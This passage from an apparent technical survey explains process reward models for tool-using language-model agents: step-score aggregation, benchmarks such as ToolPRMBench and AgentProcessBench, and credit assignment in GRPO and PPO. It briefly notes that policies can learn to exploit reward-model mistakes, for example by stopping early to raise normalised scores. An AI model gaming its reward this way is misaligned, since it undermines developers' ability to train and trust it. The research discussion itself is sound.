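Zhao and colleagues add up the step scores and subtract a penalty λ for every step. With λ = 0.1, attempt A gets 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 and attempt B gets 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, so the rule picks the right attempt. But the rule favors padded attempts, because any step that scores above λ raises the total, even if the attempt did not need it. A higher λ reduces this bias but moves the rule back towards favoring short attempts.

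In mathematics, the product and the minimum of the step scores are the standard rules, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still uses one or the other depending on the type of PRM. The choice seems to matter much less in mathematics than on ToolComp, where the best and worst rules are 37 points apart. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the product with the last step's score in best-of-8 selection, and across four generator models the average accuracies were never more than a point apart.

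One reason is probably that a single wrong line can invalidate a proof. In tool use, a low score often marks a step that did no lasting harm. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels actions that explore without contributing as "neutral", and reports that language models acting as judges have trouble telling them from errors. Ranking attempts by their lowest step score will penalize exploration whenever the reward model makes that mistake.

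Before the work on tools, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) tried the maximum when training a model on mathematics, on the idea that one decisively good step might be enough to reach the right answer. The danger, as Attempt C shows, is that the maximum ignores every step but one. This must have done limited harm on ToolComp, since the rule came close to the best possible result there. Nath and colleagues found that the highest-scoring step of the chosen attempts tended to come late, which they consider a better sign of success than a high score early on.

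### An outcome score in disguise?

The last step of a finished attempt submits the answer, and at that point the PRM and the ORM read the same text. If the highest step score usually falls on or near this step, the PRM is effectively an ORM trained differently. The choice of attempt would then depend mainly on whether the answer looks right, and hardly at all on whether the earlier steps were sound.

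Research on mathematics suggests that this is partly true but that the training still matters. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step's score ranked solutions better than the minimum or product of all the step scores. Using only the last score makes the PRM work like an ORM, yet it still beat an actual ORM. The paper suggests that training on every step may help mostly by improving the network's internal representations, rather than by making the individual step scores useful.

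However, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score did rather badly in PRMs trained on human step labels, but much better in PRMs trained on labels derived from outcomes. Its example of outcome-derived labels is Math-Shepherd, which counts a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation from it reaches the right answer (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The difference makes sense because there is nothing left to continue at the final step, so Math-Shepherd's label is whether the answer is right, while a human label there may only mean that the last line follows from the one before.

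ToolComp's labels are closer to the human kind, because GPT-4o was told to judge each step as if the earlier ones were sound. In the Japanese population example, a final step that submits the faulty program's 125.9 million is good by that standard. A PRM that scored only the last step would rate it highly, and taking the maximum step score would give the whole attempt that same rating.

That makes the maximum's success on ToolComp surprising if it does rely on the last steps. Perhaps the PRM learned more than GPT-4o's instructions covered. Some final steps in its training data were wrong because they came too early or misread a result, and telling these from good ones requires comparing the answer with the whole history. Ranking the same attempts by the last score alone would test whether the maximum relies on the last steps, but Nath and colleagues tried only the maximum, minimum, average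 and product. They also checked only the final answers of the chosen attempts, so nobody knows how many of the right answers followed from bad steps.

A single score for a whole attempt can still be about the process. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores finished attempts at programming tasks against a list of criteria and adds up the results:

score = Σ wₖ × qₖ

where qₖ, between 0 and 1, is how well the attempt meets criterion k and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The scorer takes into account how the agent located the fault, inspected the code, made the edit and tested it. It can therefore rank two failed attempts by which came closer to the fault, which a score for the outcome alone cannot do. *AgentProcessBench* reports that process signals improve best-of-n selection when combined with outcome scores, so the two do not carry exactly the same information. An ORM's narrowness comes from its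 labels more than from the number of scores it gives.

### Scoring the parts of a single call

Larger units worked better on ToolComp, but Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolPRM* that dividing a tool call into parts can help. Their PRM scores the function name in a call and then each argument. It also scores the complete set of arguments, the complete call and the complete response, which may contain several calls.

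Suppose a user asks for today's Google share price and the model calls a stock-price function with the symbol "GOOGLE". The function name is correct, but the argument is wrong because Google's symbols are GOOG and GOOGL. Separate scores for the name and the argument show which one is wrong, while a single score for the call would show only that there is a mistake.

Lin and colleagues generate about 5.1 million training labels by comparing each part with a set of correct answers, so no judge has to decide whether a step is reasonable. They also replace function and argument names with random strings, so the models must rely on the functions' descriptions instead of memorised names. Their PRM learns to predict a plus or a minus sign after each part instead of using a scoring head. The score is the probability of the plus divided by the combined probability of both signs.

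Three reward models were trained on the same data with different amounts of label detail, then tested on how often they correctly judged a complete response. With only the label for the complete response, accuracy was 98.39%. Adding every label except those for individual arguments raised it to 99.06%, and adding those as well raised it to 99.38%. Always guessing "correct" would score about 79%, the share of test responses that were correct. The differences between the models are small in absolute terms, but the error rate fell from 1.61% to 0.62%. This is further evidence that training on intermediate labels can improve the final verdict, even if nobody uses the intermediate scores.

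Lin and colleagues use PRM scores to steer the model while it is still writing the call. For each part of the call, the policy proposes several continuations, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps only the best few. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, this raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 82.79% to 85.61% and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 88.65% to 89.52%. Using an ORM to choose among complete responses gave 83.94% and 87.40%, which is slightly worse than the larger model did without it. The two methods differ in how they search as well as in the reward model, so some of the gain may come from the search. On ToolAlpaca, a second benchmark, they were practically tied for the larger model.

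The two experiments can disagree and both be right, because they deal with mistakes that have different consequences. A model writes a call from left to right and gets no observation until the call is complete, so if it chooses the wrong function, no later argument can repair the call. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend considering many options at each part of the call but keeping few, to avoid wasting computation on broken calls. Between turns, the model can react to what the tool returned, so a good search after a bad one can still lead to the right answer. This suggests scoring a call by its weakest part, but not letting one bad turn decide the score of a whole attempt.

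The labels differ in quality too. Comparing a stock symbol with a list of accepted values gives a reliable label, but GPT-4o's opinion on whether a thought is "roughly reasonable" does not. Splitting a turn into parts requires more of these opinions. But exact matching only works if someone can list the acceptable answers in advance. Dozens of differently worded queries could find the father of Charles Bretagne Marie, and exact matching would mark most of them wrong. Lin and colleagues' approach therefore suits calls with fixed fields, such as dates, symbols and identifiers, much better than web searches or programs.

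The best unit also depends on when the score has to be ready. ToolComp's best PRM needs the observation, so it can only score a call that has already run, and best-of-30 selection runs the calls of all 30 attempts. When the tools are a search engine and a calculator, these calls mainly take extra time and money. If a call deletes a file or sends a payment, the score would come too late to stop it, so a model would have to judge the call before it runs.

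## How accurately reward models judge a single tool call

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models judge a tool call before it runs. Each test case gives the model the calls and results so far, descriptions of the available tools, and two candidates for the next call. The model must pick the correct candidate over a plausible but wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

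### Where the wrong calls come from

Li and colleagues report 984 cases, but their breakdown by source adds up to 987. The cases, which include incorrect tool calls, come from four existing tests of tool use: GTA, ToolTalk, ToolSandbox and BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard).

In the first, they replay a known correct solution up to some step and ask a model for the next call. If the call's tool or main arguments differ from the solution's, it becomes the wrong call in a pair. The wrong call never runs, so the history contains no mistakes. But a task can have several good solutions, so a sound call can count as wrong because it differs from the recorded one, as with Lin and colleagues' matching.

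In the second method, used for interactive tests such as BFCL and ToolSandbox, a model attempts the whole task and the researchers keep only the failures. Another language model compares each failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a better call to replace it. These cases are closer to how agents fail in practice, but a model both locates and corrects the error, and either judgment could be wrong.

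In one BFCL case, the user asks the agent to find files with "test" in their names, then copy some of them into a backup_tests folder. The right call changes folder first, because the copy tool only works within the current folder. The wrong call copies the files straight away, using their full paths. A judge who considers only the user's request would probably prefer the wrong call.

Because both methods can mislabel pairs, three more models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku) judged whether the call labeled correct in each pair was strictly better than the other. Li and colleagues kept the pairs that all three models accepted, dropped those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the split votes. People agreed with the result on 96 of 100 randomly sampled verified pairs.

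### Results for 17 models

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the right call. The average weights the four sources equally.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial models** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
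| **Open models** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.8 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 40.7 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 43.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 |
| **PRMs for web navigation or mathematics** | | | | | |
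| WebShepherd-8B (web) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7B | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| **PRMs for tool use** | | | | | |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

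Six of the seven open models and all four PRMs from other fields average below 55%. The test set has only 445 pairs, so each average has a margin of error of about five points. The four PRMs' averages are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Their scores vary more on individual sources. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, scored 69% on ToolTalk but 30% on GTA, where it usually preferred the wrong call.

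Li and colleagues trained the last three models on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox that they kept out of the test set. All three started from Qwen3-4B. They are called ToolPRM but are unrelated to Lin and colleagues' model of the same name. The Base version learned from examples to name the better call. The CoT version learned to write a short justification first, imitating justifications by GPT-5-mini. The GRPO version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct choice.

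On GTA and ToolTalk, the two sources absent from their training, the Base and CoT versions averaged 51.6% and 56.0%, worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B at 64.9%. The GRPO version averaged 79.0%. Learning from examples may have taught the Base and CoT versions habits that only worked on the training sources.

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average of all 17 models, but only because of its score on BFCL, where no other model got above 58%. On the other three sources it averages 76%, while each of the three commercial models averages 84% or more. It is also far cheaper to run than those three.

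The BFCL results are odd because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku chose the right call less than half the time, even though they had helped vet the pairs. Many of the BFCL pairs may have come from split votes. The vetting question may also have revealed which call was meant to be better, making it easier to agree with the label than to choose without that hint.

Models do much better on simpler pairs from the same leaderboard. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) took 1,500 requests that need no earlier turns and paired each correct call with a wrong one written by one of 25 models. Most of the wrong calls had an incorrect argument value or function name. All six language models they used as judges scored above 80%. The other pairs may be harder partly because the right call can depend on what earlier calls did to the agent's working folder, as in the copying example.

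Accuracy on these pairs predicts how useful a reward model is for selection. Li and colleagues used models from their table to guide best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL, and the more accurate models gave larger gains. Models that scored below 50% often made results worse than using no reward model.

### Finding the errors in a whole attempt

Judging each step of a full attempt is harder than comparing alternative steps, because the reward model has no better alternative to compare each step with, and most of the steps may be fine. *AgentProcessBench* tests this on 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, including web research, multi-turn tool use and customer-service conversations. People labelled all 8,509 steps as correct (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong (−1).

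After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If a model misreads the father's name and then runs a well-worded search for the wrong man's father, that search gets −1. The more lenient instructions given to GPT-4o for ToolComp's training data would have allowed it.

Two experts labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of the steps before settling their differences. They could see an official solution and labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. A separate group therefore relabelled 100 attempts without seeing the models' labels, and their labels matched the original ones on 84% of steps. That 84% is a more realistic upper limit on a reward model's accuracy than 100%.

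Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode did best of the 20 language models, labelling 81.6% of the steps correctly, which is close to the agreement between the two groups of people. The best open model got 68.5%. Roughly 63% of all steps are correct according to the benchmark's statistics, so always answering "+1" (correct) would score about 63%. Eight of the eleven open models did worse than that.

Finding the first wrong step is a better test, since long attempts and runs of dependent errors do not inflate the score. The best model found it, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts. On the longest quarter of attempts in each dataset, this measure fell by 11 to 22 points depending on the model, while accuracy on all steps fell by 4 to 13. This is a serious weakness because step-level scores would be most useful on long attempts.

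The models also labeled too many steps correct, including many of the neutral ones. It is often unclear whether an exploratory search helped until later, when the agent does or doesn't use the result.

Reinforcement learning with these labels on 800 of the attempts raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. But each task has five attempts, so if the training and test sets include attempts at the same task, part of that gain could come from familiarity with the tasks.

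### Programs that run and give the wrong result

In data analysis, a call can run without an error message and still be wrong. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* calls this a silent error. In one example from the paper, an agent wrote a program to map the area within 5.5 km of some proposed roads. The program reported that it had saved the image, but the area was missing from the map. The PRM marked the step correct.

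PRMs built for general reasoning were too harsh on some errors that agents went on to correct. An agent that has not yet seen a data file, for example, may guess a column name, get an error message and correct itself. The PRMs gave such steps low scores even in attempts that ended with the right answer, whereas the language models in *AgentProcessBench* were lenient.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, attempt data-analysis questions from the DABStep benchmark. They compared ways of choosing among 4, 8 or 16 attempts.

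| How the answer was chosen | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| ThinkPRM (14B) | 33.1% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

All six PRMs from other fields, including ThinkPRM, did worse than a majority vote at every number of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues had tested ThinkPRM only without tools. Four of the six were less accurate with 16 attempts than with 4. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good attempt, but also a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

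DataPRM, the researchers' own model, can run code to check the agent's work before scoring a step. Correct steps score 1, recoverable errors 0.5 and irrecoverable errors 0. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the steps in DataPRM's training data, and people agreed with 86 of the 100 labels they checked.

Its lead is modest. On DABStep with 16 attempts, it scored 2.9 points higher than the majority vote and 1.1 points higher than a version of the method in which Qwen3-235B judged its own attempts. On 78 tasks from a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, it beat Qwen3-235B's self-assessment by one task. Running code accounted for only part of the gain. With 16 attempts, a variant that only reasoned in text reached 38.9%, adding the ability to run code raised this to 39.8%, and adding the three-level scores raised it to 40.9%. The checks used about three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a 32-billion-parameter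 reward model that only reads and reasons.

### Whether reward models carry over between fields

Other experiments find that reward models transfer to some extent to fields they were not trained for. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) found that scores from a PRM trained mainly on mathematics also correlated with right answers on science and commonsense questions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that adding step labels from formal planning problems to those from mathematics improved PRMs in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

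Transfer can also be weak between two kinds of purely formal reasoning. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM trained on artificial symbolic problems consistently improved its F1 score on mathematical solutions as the training data grew, from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, but it would still be of little practical use.

One plausible explanation is that a step in physics or logic, like one in mathematics, contains most of what a reader needs to check it. But whether a tool call is right often depends on facts outside the call, such as the current folder, the column names in a file or what an earlier search returned. A PRM trained on mathematics has had little training in checking such facts.

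General reward models trained on people's preferences between written replies have a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight that scored high on a standard benchmark of these preferences, and most did poorly on tool calls. Model size also seems to matter, since accuracy rose with size in both open model families in Li and colleagues' table.

### What the tests leave out

The tests mostly measure how well a reward model judges the action. In *ToolPRMBench*, the two candidates are tool calls, and the history consists of earlier calls and their results, so a reward model could get every case right without evaluating the agent's reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* shows the judge whole messages and counts a message that misreads a result as wrong, but under its instructions an agent should not be penalised for calling a tool without reasoning first. DataPRM gives the thought, the code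 and the output a single score. None of these accuracy figures measures how well a reward model detects bad reasoning before a good tool call.

They also give little information about how a step contributes to the attempt. *StainFlow* (2026) criticizes tests for agents that operate graphical interfaces for this. Most of those tests check whether a step is correct or which of two candidates is better. Newer benchmarks for these agents have labels for more of the attempt. One described in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) has a human label for every step and covers 177 applications.

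Accuracy on pairs also poorly predicts what happens when a reward model trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes, which may differ greatly from benchmark pairs. A benchmark's wrong calls come from models that were trying to do the task, so they are unlikely to include the calls a policy writes after learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

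A pair always contains one right call and one wrong one, but a policy may produce eight wrong calls in a row. Training the policy requires a score for each call, which choosing the better of two doesn't provide. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, first tried to train a model to score single responses containing tool calls. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in its training data and did badly on unfamiliar tasks, so they trained it to compare pairs instead. This avoids the problem when training the reward model, but a developer must still convert its comparisons into scores to train a policy with it.

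## How step scores become training updates

A reinforcement-learning update needs a number for every token the policy wrote, so a developer has to choose a rule for spreading step and final-answer scores over those tokens. Depending on the rule, the same reward model can produce a better or worse policy than training on final answers alone.

### What an outcome reward does to a good call

In GRPO, the number for each token is the advantage of the attempt it belongs to:

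A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at the question about the grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille, and only one gives the right name. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of the right attempt gets +1.73 and every token of the other three gets −0.58. A sensible search for the father gets −0.58 too if the attempt later goes wrong.

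This does limited harm because, given enough attempts, training on outcome rewards can still favor the calls that help. If all four attempts contain the same search, the one +1.73 and the three −0.58s cancel, and the search stays as probable as it was. A search that appears more often in right attempts than in wrong ones becomes more probable on balance. But each attempt is weak evidence about any one call, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer.

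*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a common multi-turn form of GRPO in which positive and negative advantages cancel over the turns in a group but may not cancel over the tool-call tokens. Suppose a group has one right and one wrong attempt of three turns each, with advantages of +1 and −1. If the right attempt writes 40 tokens of code per turn and the wrong one 60, the code tokens receive +120 and −180, a net of −60. The paper proves that the net credit to tool-call tokens is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more of them per turn than right ones, even if most attempts are right.

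The effect appeared in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a Python tool. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling Python about as often, but a growing share of its programs failed to run. Net credit for tool calls was negative in most training batches, partly because the update averages over tokens. This gives long attempts more weight, and wrong attempts tend to be long. The weighting alone turned the net credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Retries added to the problem, because the model usually calls the tool again after a failure. If the attempt still fails, a retry that ran successfully gets the same negative advantage as the call it repaired.

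### The formulas behind PPO and GRPO

Both algorithms turn advantages into an update in the same way. For each token, they compare its probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote it:

ρ = p(new) / p(old)

They then maximise the following quantity, averaged over tokens:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the quantity grows until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before and then stays flat, so pushing the probability further gains nothing. With an advantage of −1, the gain stops once the token is 0.8 times as likely. The average leaves out observations, because the policy did not write them.

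The algorithms differ in where A comes from. GRPO uses the group comparison above, and PPO uses its value model:

δⱼ = rⱼ + γ × Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ

Aⱼ = δⱼ + (γλ) × δⱼ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δⱼ₊₂ + …

Here rⱼ is the reward placed on token j, Vⱼ is the value model's estimate of the reward still to come, made just before token j, and γ is the discount factor. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the calculation relies on the actual rewards that follow rather than on the estimates. With γ and λ both at 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and Aⱼ is the sum of all rewards from token j onwards minus Vⱼ.

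In principle, PPO can credit a good search without any step scores. Suppose the value model estimates an expected reward of 0.3 before the search for the father and 0.7 after the search returns his name, but the attempt then fails and gets a reward of 0. With λ = 1, the search gets 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. With λ = 0, the last token of the search gets 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, whatever happens later. This only works if the value model's estimates are good.

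### Placing a score on each call

Ma and colleagues add the credit from outside, using the Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) that they trained on a judge's verdicts. It reads each call together with its result and gives a score s between 0 and 1. Their rule puts rewards on only a few tokens:

- the last token of call i gets α × sᵢ
- the last token of the answer gets 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
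- every other token gets 0

The weight α keeps the call scores small relative to the outcome reward. PPO uses these rewards directly to compute the advantage A. A token's advantage includes the rewards that come after it, so a call's score also affects the advantages of the tokens in the thought before it.

With their PPO weight of 0.05, a search scored 0.9 adds 0.045 to the attempt's total, while a right answer adds 1. In the example with λ = 1, the search in the failed attempt now gets 0.045 − 0.3 = −0.255 instead of −0.3, so it is still punished, but slightly less. This difference shrinks as the value model learns to predict the extra reward.

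GRPO has no value model, so the call scores also need normalising within the group. Ma and colleagues normalise each turn separately, comparing first calls only with first calls and so on, because they found that normalising all the group's call scores together taught the policy to make fewer calls. The advantage of a token is then the undiscounted normalised outcome plus α times the sum of the normalised scores of the calls still to come, each discounted by its distance in tokens.

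An invented example with four attempts shows the difference. The first calls score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Only the first two attempts make a second call, and those calls score 0.6 and 0.4. The table leaves out the weight, the discount and the outcome.

| Attempt | Call scores | All six scores pooled | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, then 0.6 | 0.93 − 0.74 = +0.19 | 1 + 1 = +2 |
| 2 | 0.9, then 0.4 | 0.93 − 1.86 = −0.93 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
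| 3 | 0.8, then stops | +0.37 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.8, then stops | +0.37 | −1 |

The six pooled scores have a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A second call that scores 0.6 is below the mean, so making it lowers the attempt's total. Attempt 1 has the better first call and the best second call in the group, yet its total is lower than those of the attempts that stopped after a weaker first call. The policy can therefore raise its total by stopping early.

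This can happen even if second calls aren't bad, as long as they score lower than first calls on average. Ma and colleagues found that they do, because an early error makes later calls less reliable. In the pooled scheme, a second call subtracts an average of 1.3 in this group. In the turn-by-turn scheme, the normalised scores of the second calls always average zero, so continuing has no penalty on average. Attempts 3 and 4 get −1 because their first calls were weaker. If all four first calls had scored the same, stopping would have earned 0.

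Turn-by-turn normalisation turned a difference of 0.1 between first calls into a gap of two units, so it can make a small error by the reward model look like a large difference in quality. If only one attempt reaches a turn, its call has no others to be compared with and gets a normalised score of zero.

Other methods also normalise by turn but combine the scores differently. *PACT* (2026) scores calls by matching them to a reference list, normalises each turn's scores over only the attempts that reach that turn, and averages the result with a normalised score for the whole attempt. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a version that adds the normalised scores of the current and later turns to the normalised outcome at full weight.

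Ma and colleagues weight the call scores by only 0.01 in GRPO, so these scores have little effect on an update. Their search experiments use five attempts per question and at most five searches per attempt. A normalised score in a group of five cannot exceed 2, so the call scores can add at most 5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the advantage. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the normalised outcome is about 0.5 or more in size. By the published formula, a good search in a failed attempt therefore still gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeded. The call scores determine the direction of the update only when all five attempts succeed or all five fail, because the outcome then gives no signal.

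### What the call scores gained

Ma and colleagues trained models on two kinds of task, answering questions with a Wikipedia search tool and solving mathematics problems with Python. The comparison models had the same tools and training, but without scores for their tool calls. The figures are average accuracies over seven question sets for search and five problem sets for mathematics.

| Task | Policy size | Algorithm | Final answer only | With call scores | Gain |
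|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3B | PPO | 32.75% | 34.93% | 2.18 |
| Search | 3B | GRPO | 42.33% | 43.49% | 1.16 |
| Search | 7B | PPO | 37.94% | 39.95% | 2.01 |
| Search | 7B | GRPO | 46.90% | 48.62% | 1.72 |
| Mathematics | 1.5B | PPO | 41.47% | 43.49% | 2.02 |
| Mathematics | 1.5B | GRPO | 43.18% | 45.42% | 2.24 |
| Mathematics | 7B | PPO | 51.76% | 53.35% | 1.59 |
| Mathematics | 7B | GRPO | 52.19% | 53.70% | 1.51 |

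All eight gains are positive, which is stronger evidence than any single gain, but they are small compared with the effects of other choices. For the 3-billion-parameter model on search questions, giving the policy a search tool raised PPO's result from 19.10% to 32.75%, and switching from PPO to GRPO raised it to 42.33%, although GRPO also learned from five attempts per question instead of one.

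Some of the averages depend on few problems. For the 1.5B model with GRPO, about two thirds of the gain comes from the 30 problems of one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 19.33% to 27.00%. On MATH500, a much larger set, the score stayed at 75.80%.

The results also depend on the weight. For the 3B model with PPO, training on final answers only gave 32.75%. Weights of 0.01 and 0.3 gave lower results, 32.17% and 30.56%, while 0.1 gave 34.14% and the chosen 0.05 gave 34.93%. Ma and colleagues compared these weights on the same seven question sets they use for their main results, so the 3B figure is the best of four tries on the test questions. Choosing the weight this way probably doesn't explain much of the effect, because the gains in the other PPO settings, with the same weight, are of similar size.

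They report 41.18% when normalisation pools all call scores in the group and 42.47% when it is done turn by turn. They don't state the model or the task, and neither figure appears in their main results, so it is unclear whether pooling is worse than having no call scores. The number of calls does fit the explanation, though. Policies averaged 2.36 calls per search question with pooling and 2.72 with turn-by-turn normalisation.

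Running the reward model during training adds only 8.8% to the time per step. In a test that used many different tools for tasks such as managing a library or booking travel, the call scores raised a 7B model's F1 score from 39.71 to 43.28.

### Folding the verdicts into one score per attempt

The verdicts on individual turns can also go into a single score for the attempt, which every token shares. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, with a method called Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks for an online shop, in the style of the τ-bench benchmark. GPT-4 plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes orders in a database. A program gives the attempt 1 if the agent's changes to the database match the reference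 and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4.1 then reads the whole conversation next to the reference and marks each turn:

- **−1** for a major deviation, such as cancelling the wrong order. An attempt can have at most one of these.
- **0** for a minor problem that the agent later corrects, or for a consequence of the major deviation.
- **1** for a turn without problems.

A correct final outcome earns 10 points, and a major deviation loses 5. The turns marked 1 earn up to 5 points in total, however long the conversation is. (The paper gives their scale as 1/T for T turns, but the cap of 5 points only follows from 5/T.) Suppose a customer wants to exchange a speaker, but the agent picks the wrong one in the fourth of six turns and the exchange fails. With marks of 1, 1, 1, −1, 0 and 0, the attempt scores 3 × 5/6 − 5 = −2.5. A flawless attempt scores 15, and one that goes wrong in the first turn and never recovers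 scores −5.

In GRPO, TARL's sum becomes the R of the advantage formula, so the three good turns in the speaker example get the same negative push as the mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, nevertheless lists TARL among the methods that reward individual turns. The verdicts do give a finer ranking of attempts. When all the attempts in a group fail, the outcome alone does not distinguish them, but TARL gives higher rewards to those that got further before going wrong.

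The untrained model solved 42.6% of the test tasks. GRPO on outcomes alone raised this to 51.3%, and adding TARL raised it to 53.9%. Adding mathematics problems as well, to keep the model from becoming overconfident and cutting its reasoning short, raised it to 57.4%. Mathematics problems without TARL brought no clear improvement. The scores are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, which would mean that TARL solved three more tasks than GRPO on outcomes alone, and TARL with mathematics seven more. The share of tasks solved in all four of four tries, a stricter measure, also rose, from 27.0% to 30.4% with TARL and to 33.9% with both.

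Tan and colleagues also tried TARL with PPO, which can take a separate reward for each turn. Placing each turn's reward on its last token made training unstable, and the policy earned lower rewards than with plain PPO. Spreading one normalised score for the whole attempt over all tokens worked better, and with the mathematics problems it reached 53.0%, against 48.7% for plain PPO. They suspect that separate rewards depend too much on the judge being right about each turn, and note that the turns after a major deviation receive hardly any penalty.

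Ma and colleagues found the opposite order. Their 3B model reached 34.93% on search questions with separate rewards, 33.58% when they combined TRM's scores into one score per attempt, and 32.75% with rewards for final answers only. The size of the rewards may explain the disagreement. In TARL, the penalty for a single bad turn is half the reward for success, whereas in Ma and colleagues' PPO version, the reward for a call is at most a twentieth of the reward for the right answer. At a weight of 0.3, their results were worse than with outcome-only training.

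### Tying each step's reward to the outcome

*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate reward for each turn but shifts it according to how the attempt ends. "Non-verifiable" in the title refers to the steps, because no answer key exists for a good search query. The tasks themselves are search questions with known answers, so a program can check the final answer by exact match.

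Their reward model, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, picks the principles that apply to the turn, such as whether the query is right for the question. It writes a short analysis and gives points out of a maximum. Dividing the one by the other gives a process score p between 0 and 1. With o as the outcome, 1 or 0, the reward for the turn is

r = p + o − 1

The formula comes from subtracting the average from each score, assuming that both averages are about one half. Only their sum matters, and it seems to be close to 1, since steps in a large sample of training attempts averaged 0.65 and the 3B policy ended up answering about 37% of the test questions correctly.

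In one example, the question asks for a former co-driver of the Finnish head of Toyota's rally team. The first query, for the head of the team, is vague and gets 4 points out of 6. The second, for that man's co-drivers, gets 6 out of 6, and the policy answers correctly. The rewards for the two turns are 0.67 and 1. If the answer had been wrong, they would have been −0.33 and 0.

The rule therefore never gives a positive reward to a turn in a failed attempt or a negative reward to a turn in a successful one. The perfect search for the father would get 0 in the failed attempt, so it would be neither punished nor credited. *VideoTIR* (2026), a method for questions about long videos, likewise gives an advantage of zero to exploratory calls in failed attempts, and a negative advantage to redundant calls.

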